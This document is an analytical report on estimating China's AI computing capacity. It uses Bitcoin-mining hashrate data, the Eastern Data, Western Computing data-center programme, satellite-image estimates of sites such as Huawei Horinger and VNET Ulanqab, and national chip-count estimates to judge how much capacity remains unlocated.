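Verkh-Neyvinsk was one enormous load at a known place, whereas Bitcoin mining in China is a test case with many small loads scattered around the country. Miners run machines that make trillions of guesses a second in a competition to earn new coins. The number of guesses per second is called the hashrate. Large hashrates are measured in exahashes (EH) per second, and one exahash is a billion billion guesses.

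China banned Bitcoin mining in June 2021. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) reports that the country's share of world hashrate fell to effectively zero in July and August, then jumped to 22.3% in September. In January 2022 it was 21.1%, second only to the United States.

The Centre estimated where mining took place from mining pools' data, not from measurements of electricity use. Most miners join pools, which combine their machines' work and share the rewards. Four pools gave the Centre data on where their members appeared to be, and the Centre's national figures match each country's share of this sample multiplied by the whole network's hashrate. Miners can appear to be elsewhere by routing their internet traffic through another country. The map put 3.1% of world mining in Germany and 2.0% in Ireland, although the Centre knew of no significant mining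 in either. One pool stopped providing data in November 2021, so the January figure comes from a smaller sample.

The Centre doubts that miners could have found or built so much hidden capacity within a month. It thinks many had kept working through the summer behind foreign addresses, then switched to Chinese ones once they felt safer. Its own figures support this:

| | August 2021 (EH/s) | September 2021 (EH/s) | Change |
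|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 120.7 | 136.7 | +16.0 |
| China | about 0 | 30.5 | +30.5 |
| All other countries | 120.7 | 106.2 | −14.5 |

China's reported hashrate rose by almost twice as much as the whole network's. Either miners elsewhere shut down many machines just as Chinese miners restarted, or the map had wrongly shown some Chinese machines as being abroad in August. The second explanation is more likely, because mining was growing quickly after the June slump.

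Many Chinese miners did switch off, so hidden traffic can't account for the whole fall. The hashrate of the entire network dropped to 57.5 EH/s on 27 June and took until December to recover to near its earlier level. Disguising a machine's location would not have changed that total.

To convert hashrate into power, an analyst has to assume how efficient the machines are. In January 2022 China's share came to about 39.6 EH/s, or 39.6 million terahashes (trillions of guesses) a second. If the average machine used 50 joules per terahash:

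Power = 39.6 million × 50 joules a second ≈ 2,000 MW

The figure would be 1,200 MW if all the machines were the best of the time, which used about 30 joules, and 4,000 MW if they were old ones that used 100. The conversion has the same weakness as the uranium estimates, because the efficiency of the hidden machines affects the result more than a few percentage points in China's share would.

Two gigawatts was about 0.2% of China's electricity use. It would have been obvious in one city, since it is more than twice the average power used by data services in Ulanqab in the first half of 2026. Spread evenly over China's roughly 330 prefectures, it would come to only 6 MW in each, less than the normal variation in demand from local industry. According to the Centre, underground miners relied mainly on small, scattered sites and off-grid electricity. Even a perfect search of the grid company's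 records would miss the off-grid electricity.

This is good evidence that a large total load can survive a ban when it consists of many small ones. It is weaker evidence that the government did not notice the load, because local officials may have known about some of the mines and tolerated them. The Centre's data cannot distinguish undetected mines from tolerated ones.

AI training would be harder to scatter in this way, because its chips have to exchange data quickly. Mining machines exchange very little data, so a few hundred can run in a shed with an ordinary internet connection. Inference is closer to mining, because separate groups of chips can answer separate requests.

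The miners were also hiding from their own government, whereas a secret AI cluster would probably have its government's help. It could use a large grid connection openly within the country, and officials could keep its consumption out of published statistics. Foreign analysts would lack the check that exposed the false zero on the mining map. Anyone can estimate Bitcoin's total hashrate from its public records, but there is no public record of the world's AI computing that analysts could compare with the known clusters to detect a hidden one.

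## China's Eastern Data, Western Computing programme as a baseline

Since 2022, China's Eastern Data, Western Computing programme has steered large data centers towards a short list of places, many of them inland and close to wind and solar farms. The government openly promotes these data centers, so the programme provides a baseline for judging whether a site is unusual. An analyst unaware of the programme might mistake a huge new building with its own substation on the Inner Mongolian steppe for something secret.

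### The hubs and the reasons for them

The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's main economic planning body, and three other government agencies outlined the programme in May 2021, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's Latest National Infrastructure Project Spotlights Computing Capabilities*. Data Center Dynamics' *China plans four more data center mega clusters* reports that the NDRC announced four western hubs in December 2021 and added four more, three of them in the east, in February 2022. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) dates the formal launch to 17 February 2022 and describes plans for ten clusters within the eight hubs.

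The NDRC argued that eastern China lacked the land and energy for more data centers while the west had plenty of both, particularly renewable energy (China Daily's *Western regions to gain computing power*). The western hubs were supposed to take work that can wait, such as storage and backup, according to China Briefing's *Eastern Data, Western Computing*. AI training can also be done far from users, but the programme began before the boom in large language models and was not designed around them.

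The table gives the computing capacity figures that Hanso collected for each hub. An EFLOPS is 10¹⁸ operations a second. Chinese documents often use "P", a thousandth of an EFLOPS.

| Hub | Clusters | Reported capacity by 2024 (EFLOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei | Zhangjiakou | 22.8 (Zhangjiakou) |
| Yangtze River Delta | Yangtze River Delta, Wuhu | no figure |
| Greater Bay Area | Shaoguan | 50.6 (Shaoguan) |
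| Chengdu-Chongqing | Tianfu, Chongqing | 18 (Sichuan and Chongqing) |
| Guizhou | Gui'an | 55 (Guizhou) |
| Inner Mongolia | Horinger | 50.6 |
| Gansu | Qingyang | 50 (Qingyang) |
| Ningxia | Zhongwei | 31 (Ningxia) |

A list by CAICT, a state research institute, includes in the Horinger cluster a data-center park that is more than 100 km from Horinger, in Jining, the main district of Ulanqab. An analyst who took the cluster's name literally would wrongly conclude that Ulanqab's data centers were outside the programme.

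### Rules on siting, efficiency and power

The Chinese government's *数据中心绿色低碳发展专项行动计划*, a 2024 plan for greener data centers, gives large new sites priority in the hub clusters. It set a target for the hub regions to have at least 60% of the country's new computing capacity by the end of 2025, so up to 40% could go elsewhere. Under the plan, a city should in principle not plan new large data centers if less than half the racks are in use at those it has had for over a year.

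Efficiency rules are stricter in the hubs than elsewhere. Hanso reports that the programme's 2022 rules required a PUE below 1.25 for eastern data centers and below 1.2 for western ones, while the national target was an average below 1.5 by the end of 2025. If a western site meets its limit, Epoch AI's usual assumption of 1.4 for companies outside the cloud giants would be too high, although peak PUE can exceed the annual average.

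Some efficient designs also make cooling harder to measure from above. Huawei's data center in Gui'an has a PUE of 1.12, and cold air enters it through louvres in the walls while hot air leaves through the roof, according to Huanqiu's *加快打造全国算力“一张网”*. A building cooled mainly this way might have far fewer chillers and fans than its load would suggest, so an analyst who relied on counting them could badly underestimate that load.

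New data centers in the hubs must get more than 80% of their electricity from renewable sources. Dagong Credit, a Chinese rating agency, notes that the government has tightened the wording of this goal from "strive for" to "ensure". Nearby wind and solar farms are therefore a predictable result of the policy.

The latency rule, which limits the delay in sending data, does little to restrict where companies build. A 2021 industry-ministry plan called for a one-way delay of less than 20 milliseconds within the hubs, as Yang (2021) reports in *新型数据中心建设强调提高算力与绿色发展*. Light travels about 200 km through optical fibre in a millisecond, so 20 milliseconds allows up to 4,000 km of cable, or less once equipment delays are included. By the end of 2025, connections between the hubs, and from every province to the hubs, met the 20-millisecond limit, according to *中国发布丨国家发改委谈全国一体化算力网建设* (2026), a report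 on an NDRC press conference.

### Investment, racks and computing capacity

Investment started more slowly than state media expected. Yicai Global's *China Gives Go-Ahead for Eight Computing Hubs, Mainly in Country's West* cites a state television estimate of more than 400 billion yuan a year for five years. Hanso reports that by June 2024 direct investment in the hubs had passed 43.5 billion yuan and had brought total investment to more than 200 billion, roughly a fifth of the expected pace. Sinocities treats 400 billion yuan as the planned total rather than an annual amount, and found announced projects worth almost three-quarters of that, though construction had not started on some of them.

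Private money has since become important, at least in Inner Mongolia. Twenty of China's 30 leading private computing companies had a presence there by mid-2026, with combined investment of more than 200 billion yuan, according to China Daily's *China bolsters construction of national computing network* (2026).

Rack totals mostly measure power. CAICT counted 8.1 million racks in use across China in 2023. The usual Chinese "standard rack" is 2.5 kilowatts, so that is about 20 gigawatts of IT power. One of Nvidia's 100-kilowatt cabinets would count as 40 standard racks.

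The official totals for computing capacity are harder to interpret, because they change in what they include and in the precision of the arithmetic.

| Date | Total (EFLOPS) | What it covers | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 268 | all data centers | 32-bit |
| June 2025 | 788 | AI computing | 16-bit |
| March 2026 | 1,882 | AI computing | not stated |
| June 2026 | 2,185 | AI computing | not stated, probably 16-bit |

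The first figure is from Hanso, the second from Tao (2025), in *China's AI compute centers*, and the others from the NDRC and China Daily. China Daily's growth rate of 177% implies about 789 EFLOPS a year earlier, which matches Tao's 16-bit figure. Much of the column's apparent eightfold rise in less than two years comes from differences in how the figures are defined.

None of these totals is in H100-equivalents, which are based on 8-bit speed. An H100 is half as fast in 16-bit arithmetic, and in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic it manages only about 67 trillion operations a second. Dividing the 2024 total by the H100's 8-bit and 32-bit speeds gives very different answers:

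268 × 10¹⁸ ÷ (1,979 × 10¹²) ≈ 135,000

268 × 10¹⁸ ÷ (67 × 10¹²) = 4 million

Neither result is a count of AI hardware alone, because the total also includes ordinary processors. A glossary from the Beijing municipal government, *名词解释*, defines computing power to include both general computing on CPUs and high-performance computing on GPUs.

The June 2026 total is more useful because it covers only AI computing. If it is a 16-bit figure without sparsity, it equals the speed of about 2.2 million H100s, or one and a half times Colossus 2. The number of H100-equivalents would be lower if many of the Chinese chips gain no speed from 8-bit arithmetic. Either way, the national total doesn't show how big the largest cluster is.

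Regional figures have the same problem. The figures in the hub table add up to 278 EFLOPS, more than the 268 that Hanso gives for the whole country in September 2024, even though they leave out Beijing, Shanghai and the rest of the Yangtze River Delta. Some date from a few months later, but that is unlikely to explain the excess. Hanso labels Ningxia's figure as 16-bit, and others probably are too. The identical figures for Shaoguan and Horinger may also be a copying error.

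### What a hub looks like from above

The inland clusters in Sinocities' mapping are planned industrial districts for data centres, with matching power infrastructure. Satellite images of them should show large halls on neighbouring plots, substations that may serve several owners, and wind turbines or solar panels nearby.

The mix of owners varies by location. In Horinger, south of Hohhot, China Telecom began work on a data center in 2011, and China Mobile later opened a huge one nearby. Huawei, the cloud company UCloud and several national banks have also built or planned sites there. Ulanqab has attracted more private companies, including Apple and the video platform Kuaishou. In Zhongwei, most of the projects Sinocities found belonged to the three state telecom companies. That has changed. By April 2026, six of China's top ten computing companies had moved into Zhongwei's main data-center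 park, according to Huanqiu's *算电协同成为业界关注热词,多地布局绿电直连重点项目* (2026).

Sinocities built its dataset from news reports and company announcements. The dataset therefore shows that many data centers in the hubs are well publicised, but it can't show how many are not, because even an ordinary site would be missing if nobody had announced it.

### Vacancy in 2025 and shortages in 2026

In May 2025 a Beijing telecommunications association reported that only 34–41% of racks were in use in the Gui'an, Qingyang and Zhongwei clusters, according to Hanso. The association found that many western data centers mostly stored data, which led analysts to joke about "Eastern Data, Western Storage". Local officials had built for subsidies and cheap land without securing customers. The founding plan, the Chinese government's *全国一体化大数据中心协同创新体系算力枢纽实施方案*, had warned against such a rush to build.

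Distance made the problem worse. A private line carrying one gigabit a second cost about 160,000 yuan a month and accounted for 75% of the total cost of some computing tasks. Data from Qingyang went west to Lanzhou before turning back east. Some western sites also had the wrong processors or software for the work eastern customers wanted to send.

By mid-2026 the complaint was a shortage of computing power. In an interview by Yang (2026), *腾讯汤道生：算力网系统远比想象复杂*, Tencent's cloud chief, Tang Daosheng, said the company did not have enough. Tencent's capital spending had grown by only 3% in 2025 because it could not buy enough GPUs. Fang Lei, an industry figure quoted in the same newspaper, said annual rents for leased data lines, which once could exceed a million yuan, had fallen to 200,000–300,000 yuan.

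A chip shortage can leave data centres empty because they have no servers to put in their racks. Dagong Credit reports that temporary shortages and long-term idle capacity coexist. An executive of the computer maker Sugon told Xinhua that scheduling work across the national supercomputing network had raised the network's utilisation from under 50% to full load (Xinhua's *“十五五”开局之年推进算力网建设观察*, 2026), but Sugon has an obvious interest in saying so.

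None of these accounts gives a newer occupancy rate for the three clusters. The 41% rise in Gui'an's data-center electricity use in 2026 suggests more servers are running there, though some may be in new buildings. Zhongwei now pays builders incentives only once they have found customers and installed equipment, which should discourage empty shells. The 34–41% occupancy figure is dated, so for now an analyst should not assume that a western hall is either mostly empty or full.

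Occupancy is also a poor measure of computing. The Beijing glossary defines it as the number of racks in use divided by the total number, so a hall could have full occupancy while most of its chips are idle.

### The national computing network and domestic chips

In April 2026 the Communist Party's Politburo made computing one of "six networks" of national infrastructure, alongside water, electricity, telecommunications, urban pipelines and logistics. The official layout became "8+10+3", which combines the existing eight hubs and ten clusters with three new zones for coordinating computing with electricity. At its June press conference the NDRC said market forces would play the decisive role in construction.

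China may soon adopt a more centralised plan. Bloomberg's *China preps $295 billion plan to fund nationwide AI buildout* reported in June that government agencies were drafting a five-year plan for a network of data centers. State companies would run most of them, and scattered sites would be linked by 2028. At least 80% of the technology, including AI chips, would come from Chinese suppliers. Bloomberg's unnamed sources said discussions were at an early stage, so the draft is not yet official policy.

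The Chinese government already plans to connect existing sites. Its *算力互联互通行动计划* aims for standard connections between public computing resources nationwide by 2028. Xinhua reports that a national monitoring and scheduling platform covers about 70% of AI computing resources. Since about 30% is not covered, a site's absence from the platform is not suspicious in itself.

Rules on chips could reduce the largest uncertainty in estimates made from images. Reuters' *China prepares US$295 billion plan to fund nationwide AI buildout* (2026) cites a Reuters report from the previous year that new data centers with any state funding must use only Chinese AI chips. Tao adds that the guidance requires projects under way to replace foreign chips. If an analyst can establish that a new site has state funding, the site is much more likely to use Huawei's Ascend chips than Nvidia's. For the 100 MW site considered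 earlier, that would favour an estimate near 27,000 H100e over one near 130,000.

The rule is less useful for identifying the chips at private sites or at sites finished before it took effect, and compliance may be incomplete. Bloomberg reports that the United States has agreed to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to Chinese customers, though shipments had not begun by June. A private campus in Ulanqab could therefore hold Chinese chips, older Nvidia chips or both.

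### Departures from the baseline

Under the programme, a large new campus in Ulanqab, Zhongwei or Gui'an would be likely to appear whether or not China was building a secret cluster, so by itself it is very weak evidence of one.

Even great size is not unusual. Huanqiu's article on Huawei's Gui'an site says that at full load, its PUE of 1.12 would save 1.01 billion kWh a year compared with a PUE of 1.35. That implies:

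IT energy = 1.01 TWh ÷ (1.35 − 1.12) ≈ 4.4 TWh a year

Average IT power = 4.4 TWh ÷ 8,760 h ≈ 500 MW

The article described the site in 2022 as handling big data, cloud-based graphics rendering and disaster-recovery backups, with plans for up to a million servers. In the first ten months of 2026, Gui'an's data centers together averaged only about 460 MW, including cooling. A campus designed for 500 MW can therefore be an ordinary cloud project, and it may take many years to reach full load or never reach it.

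The baseline helps an analyst decide whether a site is unusual, but a site that fits it can still be a frontier AI cluster. AI computing made up 96% of Hohhot's total capacity of 125 EFLOPS, according to China Information News. Xinhua openly describes a project in Qingyang with 8,800 high-density racks and a planned 108 EFLOPS. If that is a 16-bit figure, the project would have the computing capacity of about 109,000 H100s.

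A location outside the programme's hubs is the easiest departure from the baseline to notice but one of the least informative, because companies and local governments also back computing projects elsewhere. Datong, in Shanxi province, has a very large data center owned by Chindata, whose main customer is TikTok's owner, ByteDance. China Information News reports that Jiujiang, in Jiangxi, offers subsidies for computing and electricity. The Chongqing municipal government's *重庆市建设新型能源算力枢纽实施方案* (2026) openly supports clusters of 10,000 or more AI chips in Xinjiang. A large cluster inside a military base, or somewhere with neither cheap power nor a data-center zone, would be harder to explain.

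Construction speed is limited evidence of a frontier AI cluster. Huawei and VNET have taken one to two years to build data halls in Inner Mongolia. Going from bare ground to full operation in six months would be unusual, but a company might manage it with prefabricated parts or because it was in a hurry. SpaceXAI had the first part of Colossus 2 running in under eight months. Speed is even less informative if the owner installs chips in an existing empty hall.

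The renewable-energy rule would explain direct lines from wind farms, solar farms and batteries to a data center in a hub. A coal or gas plant supplying only the data center would be more surprising, because it would conflict with that rule. But it could be a stopgap until the grid connection was ready, or a plant that an aluminium smelter no longer needed.

Local governments like to advertise their data centers, and state companies usually buy equipment through public tenders, so a site of several hundred megawatts with no announcement, tender or planning notice would stand out. But private companies can negotiate with suppliers directly, and one with restricted foreign chips has a commercial reason to keep quiet. The documents may also exist only on a local website that foreign analysts have not found.

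**Security perimeter.** Fences, cameras and guarded gates are normal at data centers, especially those holding bank or government records. Several national banks have planned sites at Horinger, and Apple keeps Chinese users' data in Gui'an. Double fences with watchtowers, barracks or air defences would be much more unusual and would point to a military or intelligence owner, but that owner might be using the building for communications or storage rather than AI.

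Several departures from the baseline are more informative than one, but an analyst should not count them as independent, because a military data center would probably be outside the hubs, unadvertised and heavily guarded whatever its computers did. A project in Shuanghe, Xinjiang, shows how misleading a few of these features can be. It is 50 km from the border with Kazakhstan, in a region missing from the original list of hubs, and is overseen by the Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps, a paramilitary state organisation. Yet Hanso found its cost, floor area and planned computing capacity in public Chinese sources. The planned 5 EFLOPS would match only about 5,000 H100s, even if the figure is for 16-bit arithmetic.

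Researchers could measure how unusual missing publicity is by picking a random sample of large data centers from satellite images of the hubs, without consulting any list, and searching Chinese records for each one. Finding no tender or announcement for a new site would mean little if a third of ordinary sites also had none, but it would be a good reason to look more closely if almost all of them had one.

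## Chinese AI sites measured from orbit

Epoch AI has published image-based estimates for several Chinese AI sites, including Huawei's data center at Horinger, VNET's campus in Ulanqab and Alibaba's data center at Zhangbei. Together, these three have an estimated 560 MW of IT power and a computing capacity of 236,000 H100 equivalents, about a sixth of Colossus 2's capacity. Some sites described in news reports would be much larger, but outsiders know about them mainly from anonymous sources and company announcements.

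### Huawei Horinger

*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) summarises a longer report that Epoch AI published on 6 November 2026. The Horinger campus has three zones, and builders demolished villages to make room for its data centers. Epoch AI dates the start of land clearing in all three zones to October 2023. The West and South zones later received enough cooling for AI servers, but the North Zone did not, so the estimate excludes it. The exclusion is reasonable but could be wrong, because a building cooled with outside air, like Huawei's in Gui'an, needs less visible equipment.

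| Estimated start | Building | Total IT power (MW) | Total H100e | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 June 2025 | 1 | 42 | 19,000 | coloured fringes on tower fans |
| 12 May 2026 | 4 | 87 | 41,000 | fringes and parked cars |
| 18 August 2026 | 5 | 170 | 81,000 | fringes |
| 22 December 2026 (projected) | 2 | 216 | 104,000 | local government notice |
| February 2028 (projected) | 6 | 351 | 141,000 | earlier construction times |

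The evidence that these buildings are running is good compared with that for other Chinese sites. On 5 March 2026, vapour was visible above some of Building 1's cooling towers but not above Building 4's, and a crane still stood over Building 4, which suggests that Building 4 was not yet at full load. Building 1's start date is less certain, because the fans turning in June 2025 could have been part of a cooling test.

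The power figures include a large adjustment for empty racks. Cottier and Bye put the campus's IT power capacity for AI at up to 286 MW. Epoch AI then applies the surrounding area's 76% rack occupancy:

286 MW × 0.76 ≈ 217 MW

This matches the 216 MW projected for the first four buildings. Without the adjustment, the three operating buildings would have about 224 MW and 107,000 H100 equivalents.

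According to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, Epoch AI also checked its estimate against the capacity of the substation (304 MW) and the backup generators (230 MW). If these four buildings can draw no more than 304 MW from the grid, they could not run with full racks. At a PUE of 1.2, the limit for western hubs, the 286 MW of IT power for full racks would require 343 MW in total, while the adjusted figure of 217 MW would require only 260 MW. The substation's capacity therefore gives some support to the adjustment.

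Xataka reports that the operating buildings hold an estimated 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs. Epoch AI inferred these counts from Huawei's chip sales, not from the images.

Epoch AI's figure of 7% for Horinger's computing capacity relative to Colossus 2 is the product of two ratios, based here on the 946 MW and 1,112,000 H100e that Epoch AI gave for Colossus 2 in August:

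Power: 170 ÷ 946 ≈ 0.18

H100e per megawatt: 476 ÷ 1,175 ≈ 0.41

Computing capacity: 0.18 × 0.41 ≈ 0.07

Xataka takes the comparison as evidence that China lacks chips rather than electricity. The lower efficiency of Huawei's chips accounts for a factor of about 2.5 of the difference, but the site also has less than a fifth of the power. A chip shortage could also explain the lower power, since Huawei has little reason to equip halls it cannot fill, but the images do not show why the site is small.

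The percentage depends on the date. By late November Epoch AI put Colossus 2 at 1,475,000 H100e, which would reduce Horinger's share to 5.5%. Adding Building 2 would bring it back to 7%. Even if the racks had been full, the August figure would have been just under 10%, so the occupancy adjustment does not explain the gap.

Epoch AI's projection for 2028 is less certain. It estimates Building 6's opening date from how long other buildings took, about two years on average for earlier ones at Horinger and 550 days for a similar one at Huawei's Wuhu campus. With the Ascend 950DTs that Epoch AI expects, the building would provide only 274 H100e per megawatt, compared with 476 for the buildings running now. The unit may partly explain why a newer chip looks less efficient, which is odd, because it counts 8-bit integer arithmetic for older Ascend chips, while AI training in 8-bit generally uses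 floating-point arithmetic. If so, 81,000 H100e overstates the present site's capacity for that kind of training.

### VNET Ulanqab

VNET, a company that builds and rents out data centers, has the larger site by Epoch AI's estimates, with 221 MW of IT power and 123,000 H100e. Epoch AI dates the start of land clearing to late March 2024. In February 2025 five buildings were under construction, with chillers in place but no finished roofs, and by August work had started on nine.

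| Building | Structure complete | Assumed start | Total IT power (MW) | Total H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2025 | July 2025 | 38 | 21,000 |
| 2 and 5 | August 2025 | November 2025 | 171 | 94,000 |
| 4 | September 2025 | December 2025 | 221 | 123,000 |
| All nine | not yet | September 2027 (projected) | 700 | 388,000 |

The starting dates here are less well supported than those at Horinger. Epoch AI adds three months for installing servers to the date when each structure looked finished, and its timeline mentions no vapour or turning fans. The actual gap could be much longer. Huawei's Building 4 was complete in February 2025 except for some cooling towers, but Epoch AI did not consider it operational until May 2026, almost 15 months later. A similar delay at VNET would have pushed the last three openings to late 2026.

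Local electricity statistics are consistent with VNET's campus running as estimated, but cannot confirm it because Ulanqab has 84 data-center projects. At a PUE of 1.2 and 60–80% average load, a campus with 221 MW of IT power would draw about 160–210 MW. Data services in the city used 420 MW more on average in the first half of 2026 than in the first half of 2025, when none of VNET's buildings had opened. The campus could therefore account for 38–50% of the increase.

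Epoch AI thinks ByteDance may own and use the chips, but labels both attributions "speculative". The chip type is also uncertain. Epoch AI assumes Ascend 910Cs, each worth about 0.76 of an H100, so the campus would need roughly 160,000 of them. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, estimates in *How Much Compute Does China Have?* that China had acquired 650,000. One campus could have received about a quarter of those, but that is a large share to attribute to an unconfirmed tenant.

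VNET's lead over Horinger also partly reflects different assumptions about empty racks, because Epoch AI's timeline for VNET mentions no occupancy adjustment. Reducing VNET's estimate by the same 24% would give 168 MW and 93,000 H100e. VNET would still rank first, but by 15% instead of 52%, a lead well within the margin of error.

The projection of 700 MW depends on buildings that were unfinished in the latest high-resolution image, from 6 May 2026. In that image, Building 9 had all its chillers and needed only a roof, so Epoch AI expects it to open by the end of the year. Overall, the western group is going up more slowly than the first buildings did. By Epoch AI's dates, Building 1 took 15 months from clearing to operation and Building 2 took 19, although Epoch AI says the first buildings took roughly a year each.

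### Alibaba Zhangbei

Zhangbei has almost exactly the same estimated IT power as Horinger but much less computing capacity.

| Site | IT power (MW) | H100e | H100e per MW | Chips assumed | Latest high-resolution image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Horinger | 170 | 81,000 | 476 | Ascend 910C, 910B | 20 August 2026 |
| Alibaba Zhangbei | 169 | 32,000 | 189 | Nvidia H20 | 22 December 2025 |
| VNET Ulanqab | 221 | 123,000 | 557 | Ascend 910C | 6 May 2026 |

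The 2.5-fold difference comes from the assumed chips. Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with American export controls, which restrict arithmetic speed. Epoch AI's estimate for Zhangbei, as republished by Globaia (2026), assumes 213,211 H20s. ChinaTalk estimates that China bought about 1.5 million, so Alibaba would need to have put 14% of them at this site, which is plausible for one of China's largest cloud companies. But Zhangbei's chillers could look exactly the same if its halls contained Huawei's chips in Horinger's proportions, and the site would then have only about 80,000 H100e.

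A site with a low H100e figure can still be useful for AI. ChinaTalk notes that the H20 has unusually high memory bandwidth and is arguably better than the H100 at inference, even though it does only about 15% as much 8-bit arithmetic. An analyst comparing the two sites should therefore specify which kind of work the comparison covers.

The power estimate is also weak, because half of it rests on an expectation. In Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei*, an image from September 2025 shows a large substation connected to transmission lines and new chillers installed on three buildings, which together have 85 MW of IT power. In December the chillers on the other three buildings also looked complete, but some on Buildings 4 and 5 appeared to have snow in their fan holes, which warm air from a working chiller would have melted. Epoch AI still expected all three of these buildings to be ready by 3 January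 2026, which doubled its estimate to 169 MW, and it lists no later image to confirm this.

Snow is visible on units even when their fans are too small to leave coloured fringes. It shows that those units are idle, but in cold weather the building may still be running.

### Gigawatt sites known from press reports

In July 2026 Bloomberg reported that the AI developer Z.ai had finished a 1 GW data center containing only Chinese chips. Part of the site was already operating, according to TechNode's *Z.ai completes construction of a 1GW-class AI data center using Chinese chips* (2026). Taken literally, the 1 GW figure would make the site several times larger than any of the three above.

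Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* notes that the report of the data center came from one anonymous source, who did not disclose the site's location, cost or construction timeline. Without a location, analysts don't know where to look in satellite images, and nobody seems to have published an image-based estimate of the site.

One reason to doubt that the site uses anything near a gigawatt is the number of chips that would require. With a PUE of 1.2, a gigawatt of facility power supports 833 MW of IT power, enough for about 555,000 chips at Horinger's average of about 1.5 kW per chip. That is about two-thirds of the 812,000 AI chips that Tom's Hardware says Huawei shipped in the previous year. Bloomberg's source said only that Z.ai had several clusters with more than 10,000 chips each. Five clusters of 10,000 would need about 75 MW of IT power.

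The Next Web's *A Chinese AI lab just built a giant data centre* describes the site as a working, gigawatt-scale data center, which goes beyond the evidence. Tom's Hardware points out that China can build a gigawatt-scale building much faster than it can make the chips to fill it. Everything in Bloomberg's account would be consistent with a site planned for a gigawatt that has only a small first installation.

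DeepSeek's planned site is easier to locate because Bloomberg's sources named the city, Ulanqab. *DeepSeek Plans 1GW Data Center in Inner Mongolia, China* (Oladimeji, 2026) relays the first report, from late July, of a 1 GW data center there that would be partly operational by the end of 2027 or early 2028. DeepSeek has not confirmed the project, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*.

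TechNode reports that DeepSeek plans to order at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs for inference. At 1,776 watts and 0.49 H100e per chip, they would need 284 MW of IT power and provide about 78,000 H100e. They would fill roughly a third of a one-gigawatt site and give DeepSeek slightly less computing capacity than Huawei already has at Horinger.

Analysts could test this report fairly soon with satellite images. VNET's first buildings in Ulanqab took 15 to 20 months from land clearing to their estimated openings. If DeepSeek's take as long, land clearing should begin between about spring and autumn 2026. Analysts could list every large area newly cleared around the city in that period and rule out those belonging to known projects. If none remained by early 2027, the opening date, or the whole report, would look doubtful.

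On 6 August 2026, Envision announced the completion of its Galaxy Campus, a huge building in Ulanqab. China Daily's *World's largest AI computing facility completed in Inner Mongolia* (2026) says it can support up to one million AI accelerators. But the first phase is only 120 MW, enough to run at most 68,000 chips at the 950DT's power consumption, or 7% of the advertised million.

This gap between plans and operating capacity is normal in the region. The research firm Trivium China (2026) reports that Inner Mongolia plans to invest 731.1 billion yuan in computing infrastructure, and that projects already operating account for only 7.46% of that sum.

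### Planned Nvidia clusters in Xinjiang

In 2025 Bloomberg investigated plans for 39 data centers in the western regions of Xinjiang and Qinghai. They were to contain more than 115,000 of Nvidia's restricted Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100 and H200. Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* describes one planned cluster of about 80,500 chips. At 1.3 kW per chip, that cluster would need about 105 MW of IT power, so it should be large enough to recognise in satellite images if it is built as planned.

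Obtaining the chips would be harder. ChinaTalk estimates that 140,000 H100e of computing capacity was smuggled into China in 2024, so these projects alone would have required about four-fifths of that year's total. Wccftech's *Chinese AI Firms Plan Massive Domestic Data Centers* reports that Bloomberg's American sources did not know of the projects, which suggests that the projects were either strictly confidential or still being planned. It seems more likely that they were still being planned, since the plans themselves were discoverable.

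One computing center in Xinjiang was already complete. Chinese officials gave its capacity as 24,000 petaflops, which Tom's Hardware treats as equivalent to about 12,000 H100s. That is correct if the officials meant 8-bit arithmetic, but if they meant 16-bit arithmetic, which Chinese totals often use, the equivalent is about 24,000. If the chips were H100s, a satellite image good enough to estimate the center's IT power could help determine which number is right.

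### How much of China's computing capacity analysts have located

ChinaTalk estimates China's total by adding up chips instead of buildings. Its estimate is 2.8 million H100e, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

| Source of the chips | Median estimate (H100e) | Range (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese manufacturers | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
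| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |

In a companion article, Nick Corvino worked back from the needs of Chinese AI models and reached nearly the same total. The agreement is encouraging but could partly be luck, because ChinaTalk is confident in the figure only to within an order of magnitude.

More than a third of the total is computing capacity outside China, particularly in Southeast Asia, so no search of Chinese territory could find it. Without it, the median falls to about 1.8 million H100e. A reader's comment under the article cites a government speech that put China's AI computing at 1,590 EFLOPS at the end of 2025. If that is a 16-bit figure, it equals the speed of 1.6 million H100s, which is reasonably close to ChinaTalk's number.

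ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* reports a newer and higher estimate from the Institute for Progress of 4.6 million H100e, about 1 million of it through foreign clouds. The table compares three totals for computing capacity inside China with the capacity of the three measured sites at about the same time. The comparison assumes the ChinaTalk estimate dates from about March 2026.

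| Estimate of the total | Total inside China (H100e) | Three measured sites (H100e) | Unlocated share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk, about March 2026 | 1.8 million | 174,000 | 90% |
| Chinese government, June 2026 (if 16-bit) | 2.2 million | 196,000 | 91% |
| Institute for Progress, October 2026 | 3.6 million | 236,000 | 93% |

The low and high ends of ChinaTalk's three domestic categories total 1.1 million and 3 million H100e, which leaves 85–94% of that capacity unlocated. Any other Chinese sites that analysts have measured would lower that share. Still, the located share of 6–15% is far below the 44% of global AI computing capacity that Epoch AI estimated its database covered in September 2026.

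The gap is much smaller in Inner Mongolia. Trivium China puts the region's AI computing at 277 EFLOPS, about 17% of the national total. If that is a 16-bit figure, it is equivalent to 280,000 H100s. Horinger and VNET's campus had an estimated 164,000 H100e in May 2026, or 59% of that. Zhangbei, which is outside the region, has 32,000 H100e, which would be only about 2% of capacity in the rest of the country. Much of the national gap is therefore probably due to where analysts have looked.

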